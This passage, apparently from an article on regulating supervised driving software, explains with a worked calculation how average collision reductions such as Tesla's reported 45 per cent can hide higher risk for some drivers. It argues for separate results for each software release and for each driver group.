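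Results also come as averages. Suppose that a supervised system cuts collisions by 60 per cent for nine drivers in ten and doubles them for the tenth, who reacts too slowly to correct its errors. If all of them drive equally far and started with the same risk, total collisions fall by 44 per cent:

- 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.56 of the original number

Tesla reports a 45 per cent reduction on motorways. This is an average, so it could hide a doubling of risk for some drivers, though nothing in Tesla's figures suggests one. Tesla argues that regulators should judge the driver, the monitoring and the network together. That is reasonable for a supervised system, but the combined result may not hold for a driver who differs from the average.

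To judge whether the system is safe, an engineer who knew exactly how the network chose its path would still need to know how often dangerous situations occur and how drivers respond to them. Explicit driver models are fully readable but can still describe human drivers incorrectly. The reference driver, for example, lacks people's ability to anticipate.

Outcome evidence, if independently checked, can justify approving a fixed version of the software for the kinds of drivers and roads that produced the data. It is much weaker support for approving a new version or for use by an unusual driver. Regulators could strengthen the evidence in these cases, without inspecting the network's internals, by requiring separate results for each software release and for groups of drivers with different measured takeover times.
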